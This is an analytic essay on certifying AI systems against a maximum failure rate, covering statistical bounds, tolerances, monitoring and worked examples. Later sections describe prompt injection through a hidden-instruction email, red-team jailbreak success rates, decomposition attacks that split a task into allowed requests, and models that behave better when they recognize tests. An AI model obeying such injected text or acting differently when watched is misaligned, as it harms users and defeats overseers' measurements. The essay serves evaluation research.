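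Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, in internal use, got around restrictions in "less than 0.01% of monitored completions", but doesn't give the number of completions. A rate of 0.01 percent is 100 times T and would mean 10,000 cases at the running example's volume. Anthropic also acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterize with any feasible number of investigations. Its automated audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model. Even if those sessions were a random sample of real use, finding no cases of a behavior could only bound its rate below 0.07 percent.

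Some reports describe zero observed failures in words rather than as a count. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning an easily found and widely usable way around the safeguards that gives attackers serious new abilities. To turn that statement into a bound on the failure rate, a reader would need to know how many attempts were made and what kind they were.

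OpenAI's replays are closer to what a criterion needs, because OpenAI publishes both the count and the total. The 34 severe flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 coding tasks give an upper bound of about 0.08 percent on the flag rate. Reporting on attacks has been less complete. In a comparison of cards for older models, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without breaking them down by the settings in which an agent might be attacked. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates for each setting. A relative improvement can't show that a model's failure rate is below a ceiling, because a model that fails half as often as the previous one could still fail at a thousand times the permitted rate.

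The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, asks developers to define in advance what would make each large-scale risk acceptable, but it doesn't set a maximum failure probability. Developers have to set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. They also have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

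### Should the limit be a probability?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability (T, in the terms used here) and the range of inputs over which it applies. A technical test then computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system gets its certificate only if that bound is at or below T.

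The best argument for a public limit on failures is that it separates a value judgment from an engineering one. No experiment can determine how many deleted databases are acceptable. Levy and Perl compare the choice to a speed limit, which leaves some drivers unsafe but reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for getting around. A public limit also makes the certificate falsifiable, since a regulator can repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

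Their second stage is much weaker. For each test input, their tool makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. This is much like the Gaussian baseline that did poorly in Wu and Hilton's tests. In a check on a language model with random typing errors, the tool's estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. An error of that size is small next to a score of 94 percent, but it is 1,700 times the developer's tolerance. Levy and Perl also report that the scores for language models often don't follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds.

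They use Hoeffding's inequality to combine the results for many inputs. Their worked example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, at 99 percent confidence. They note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give it. It is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images even if the system never makes a mistake, compared with 4.6 billion for a test that counts failures and finds none. The example also sets its limit per hour but tests single images, and a braking system processes a great many images in an hour. These problems aren't an argument against having an authority set the limit, since direct sampling could replace the second stage.

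Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, are more doubtful about basing decisions on probability. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which is a level of ability beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold might require that releasing a model not raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold might require that the model be unable to guide a novice through acquiring one.

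They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because people care about harm and a limit set beforehand makes it harder to rationalize a convenient answer. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and a hard limit would give developers a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then relying on the capability thresholds. If the estimates improve, risk thresholds can play a larger part. Like Levy and Perl, they think it is most legitimate for public authorities to set the limit.

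Their objection is strongest for harms that depend on who the attackers are and what else they can do, and weaker for leaked credentials or deleted databases, which a developer can count. Capability thresholds also lose much of their advantage if nobody states in advance what result would cross them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's latest biological tests. He agrees that the model didn't cross the next threshold but asks what higher score would have. A developer who sees the score before deciding what would cross the threshold is open to the motivated reasoning that Koessler and colleagues want to prevent.

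A numerical bound can also suggest more precision than it has. An upper bound of 0.6 in a million depends on the judge, the test environment and the choice of prompts, and the error probability δ covers none of these unless the developer builds them in. The aviation software guidance DO-178B omits a numerical error rate for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses verbal estimates instead, calling some forms of misalignment "unlikely" or "very unlikely" and harm from others "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

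Describing a risk in words avoids the appearance of measurement, but it also rests on assumptions, and it is hard to say how much risk remains when an "unlikely" problem has a "somewhat likely" remedy. The choice between words and numbers should depend on how much the developer can test. Below Kaur's boundary, where even a run with no failures would barely change anyone's mind, a number is probably false precision. A tolerance of one in a million is above that boundary for a developer who can run 34.1 million trials.

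### A specimen criterion

For the running example, a criterion could read as follows:

1. A trial is one request drawn at random from the past month's traffic, together with everything the complete system does in response. A model judges every trial, and people read every trial that it flags.
2. The tolerance T is one in a million, which is 100 serious failures divided by the highest volume expected in the period.
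3. The system passes if the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, corrected for failures that the judge misses, is at or below T. It fails if the 95 percent lower bound is above T. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the system doesn't go into full release.
4. The test is large enough to estimate the rate to within T/2 or to within 50 percent.
5. The error probability of 5 percent covers all the statistical claims behind a pass, including those about the judge.
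6. Extrapolated estimates can plan a test or stop a release, but they can't replace the test.
7. The certificate lapses at the end of the period, or earlier if the system changes or its traffic goes outside stated limits.
8. After release, the developer pauses the system if any block of 10 million requests produces 20 confirmed failures.

The first clause covers the complete system because the model is only one part of it. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, a safety filter sent 95 percent of the answered requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 9 percent of all attack attempts succeeded, but none did on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A certificate for Fable 5.1 alone would have missed all of those failures, and changing the filter could change the failure rate even if both models stayed the same.

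Dividing the acceptable number of failures by the volume gives the right T only if the developer wants to limit the average number of failures per period. If the failure rate equaled that T, almost half of all periods would have more than 100 failures. For the chance of that to be at most 5 percent, T has to be about 0.85 in a million.

Severity can enter through weights. Levy and Perl split their limit among kinds of failure and weight each by how often the conditions for it arise, and a developer can do the same with harm. Suppose one deleted database is as bad as five leaked credentials. The criterion then limits the leak rate plus five times the deletion rate. A system with 0.5 leaks and 0.3 deletions per million requests has a total failure rate of 0.8 in a million, which is below T, but a weighted rate of 2.0 in a million, which is twice T. (Weighted failures no longer count as simple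 yes-or-no outcomes, so it is easier to give each kind its own tolerance.)

The criterion uses an upper bound because a point estimate would make small tests easier to pass. A system that fails at twice the tolerated rate has a 37 percent chance of completing 500,000 trials without a failure. Its estimated failure rate would then be zero, which satisfies any limit, while its upper bound would be six in a million.

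### Choosing the margins and sharing the error

The absolute margin ε_a has to be a fraction of the failure-rate limit T, because with a margin as large as T, a system that fails at a rate of T could receive an estimate of zero. Half of T is a reasonable choice if the developer only wants to know whether the failure rate is comfortably below the limit.

The relative margin ε_r depends on what the developer would do with the estimate. Suppose the developer would respond to one failure rate by adding a filter and to a rate c times higher by withdrawing the product. The two cases are distinguishable if the highest estimate allowed for the lower rate is no higher than the lowest estimate allowed for the higher rate:

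1 + ε_r ≤ c(1 − ε_r), which gives ε_r ≤ (c − 1)/(c + 1).

A relative margin of 50 percent can therefore separate rates that differ by a factor of three. Separating rates that differ by a factor of two takes a margin of one third, and with ε_a still at T/2, Chen's formula then requires about 49 million trials instead of 34.1 million. The extra 15 million trials are unnecessary if no decision depends on so small a difference. The margins determine the number of trials and the accuracy of the published estimate, but whether the system passes depends on the exact bound.

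How to divide δ among kinds of failure depends on how the developer uses the results. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, and the developer tests each one separately and enables those that pass. If every tool's failure rate is exactly at its tolerance, and each test has a 5 percent error probability, the chance that at least one unacceptable tool passes is 64 percent. Giving each test a twentieth of the 5 percent keeps the total chance at or below 5 percent, but doubles the length of the clean run each tool needs to pass.

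If a single failed test blocks the release, the verdict doesn't require splitting the 5 percent error probability among the 20 tests. A system that exceeds one of the tolerances can be released only if it passes the test for that tolerance, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. But if the developer also publishes the 20 upper bounds, readers will probably add them up. The sum is reliable only if all the bounds hold at once, and ensuring that with 95 percent confidence does require splitting the error probability.

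### Screening, expiry and monitoring

The rule on extrapolation lets a developer use an extrapolated estimate to reject a system or choose the size of a test, but not to approve a system. Errors in the permitted uses would at worst waste a run or delay a product, while approval based on an estimate that missed one kind of failure could put a dangerous system into use.

Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever the system or its conditions of use change materially. The upper bound determines how much traffic can grow before that is necessary. If the bound is 0.57 failures in a million, the limit of 100 failures holds up to about 176 million requests, and the certificate no longer applies beyond that. If the volume stays the same but a new kind of use appears that fails 100 times in a million, it can make up only about 0.4 percent of traffic before total failures could exceed 100. Growth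 and new uses draw on the same margin, so more of one leaves less room for the other. A time limit is also useful, because OpenAI found that failure rates can shift from week to week without a new model.

The monitoring rule has to catch a system that fails too often without regularly pausing an acceptable one over a chance run of failures. At a failure rate of T, a block of 10 million requests averages 10 failures and has a 0.3 percent chance of reaching the 20 that trigger a pause, so a system exactly at the limit has about a 3 percent chance of triggering one over the ten blocks in the period. A system at 3T has a 98 percent chance of triggering a pause in the first block. At 15T, the 20th failure would come after about 1.3 million requests. These figures assume that the judge catches every failure and people confirm it at once. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, people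 would also have to read about 10,000 false flags in each block.

### Three systems under the criterion

Suppose the judge has caught all 30 known failures in a calibration set. If half of the 5 percent error probability is assigned to this check, the judge's detection rate is bounded below by 0.88. The other half is assigned to the failure count. In 34.1 million trials, a system passes with up to 19 confirmed failures and fails with 45 or more. If the judge's actual detection rate is 90 percent, a system with a true failure rate of T/2 has about an 85 percent chance of passing.

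| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 34.1 million | 5.5 million | 34.1 million |
| Confirmed failures | 9 | 52 | 28 |
| Raw estimate (per million) | 0.26 | 9.5 | 0.82 |
| 95% lower bound (per million) | 0.14 | 7.4 | 0.58 |
| 95% upper bound (per million) | 0.57 | 13.8 | 1.34 |
| Verdict | passes | fails | undecided |

System B reaches the 52-failure limit in Chen's stopping rule after about a sixth of the planned trials. The developer could have rejected it at the 45th failure but kept testing long enough to estimate its failure rate. Even the lower bound on that rate implies an average of 740 serious failures in the period.

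System C shows most clearly why the bound matters. Under a rule based on the estimate, the developer would release it, since 0.82 in a million is below T, but the true rate could plausibly be a third above the limit. If the true rate is 0.82 in a million, a test with a 95 percent chance of passing the system would take about 300 million trials, three times the traffic of the whole period. The developer could avoid that much testing by releasing the system to less traffic. At the upper bound, the expected number of failures reaches 100 after about 74 million requests. Capping traffic there changes only the volume and keeps the limit of 100 failures, so the developer isn't moving the limit after seeing the result. The cap has to turn requests away at random, though, or the remaining traffic would no longer match the test.

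System A's pass holds only if failures are no more than about 1.7 times as common in production as in the test, because above that ratio its upper bound exceeds T. OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median and 21 at worst. The certificate should therefore state the 1.7 limit so that a regulator can decide whether the margin is wide enough. If production failures were 21 times as common as estimated, the monitoring rule would pause System A after about 3.6 million requests and 20 failures.

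### Attackers who choose their inputs

The criterion assumes that requests come from a stable population, but attackers' requests do not. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran two versions of an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in the same 40 coding scenarios. The first succeeded in 9 percent of attempts, and the second, which had trained longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 57 percent. Both are failure rates for the same product, and a better attacker could produce a higher one.

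Attackers also repeat what works. Anthropic gives the example of an email whose hidden instructions compromise every AI agent that summarizes it. The number of failures then depends on how many inboxes the attacker sends it to, and the failures all have the same cause, so a bound that assumes independent trials doesn't apply.

In other cases, an attack can succeed even though no single request is a failure. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a complete working attack from it alone. But in four sessions, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, then finished the attack with a weaker model. A judge that labels requests one at a time would have counted no failures in those sessions. A developer needs a separate criterion for attacks, perhaps one that sets a limit on what a skilled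 team can achieve with a stated amount of time, access and outside help.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves better when it notices a test will have a lower failure rate in the test than in use. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for such awareness, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A high score means that a judge linked the model's internal signs of awareness to a specific choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

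The evidence so far suggests that awareness of being tested has a modest effect on behavior. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes how an older model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of this awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported only modest effects on behavior for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. But these results concern fairly common behaviors.

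When failures are rare, the error from test awareness depends on how often the model recognizes the tests it would otherwise fail. If it recognizes a share a of those tests and behaves well in them, the measured rate is only (1 − a) times the true rate. A share of 43 percent would raise System A's upper bound from 0.57 to 0.99 in a million, which just passes. A share of 99 percent would raise it to 57 in a million. The average level of awareness across all tests doesn't show which share is closer to the truth, since a model could be unaware in most ordinary requests but recognize the few tests that offer a chance to do serious harm.

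### Catastrophes that can happen only once

Some harms are so severe that even one is unacceptable. If a developer wanted at most a 1 percent chance of one such event in 100 million requests, T would be 10⁻¹⁰, and certifying that rate would take 30 billion trials without a failure, or 300 periods of traffic. Even that calculation assumes that failures occur independently across requests. Copies of one model share the same flaws and could all fail under the same new conditions, so a long clean record before those conditions arise is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards.

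For these harms, capability thresholds and structured arguments are a better fit than a failure rate. Anthropic's claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment in all settings rests on four lines of support, including experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training and its own alignment tests. Readers can examine and dispute each one. But they may share a weakness. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment tests and some of the experience with earlier models could be misleading in the same way, and the four lines together would provide less support than if they were independent.
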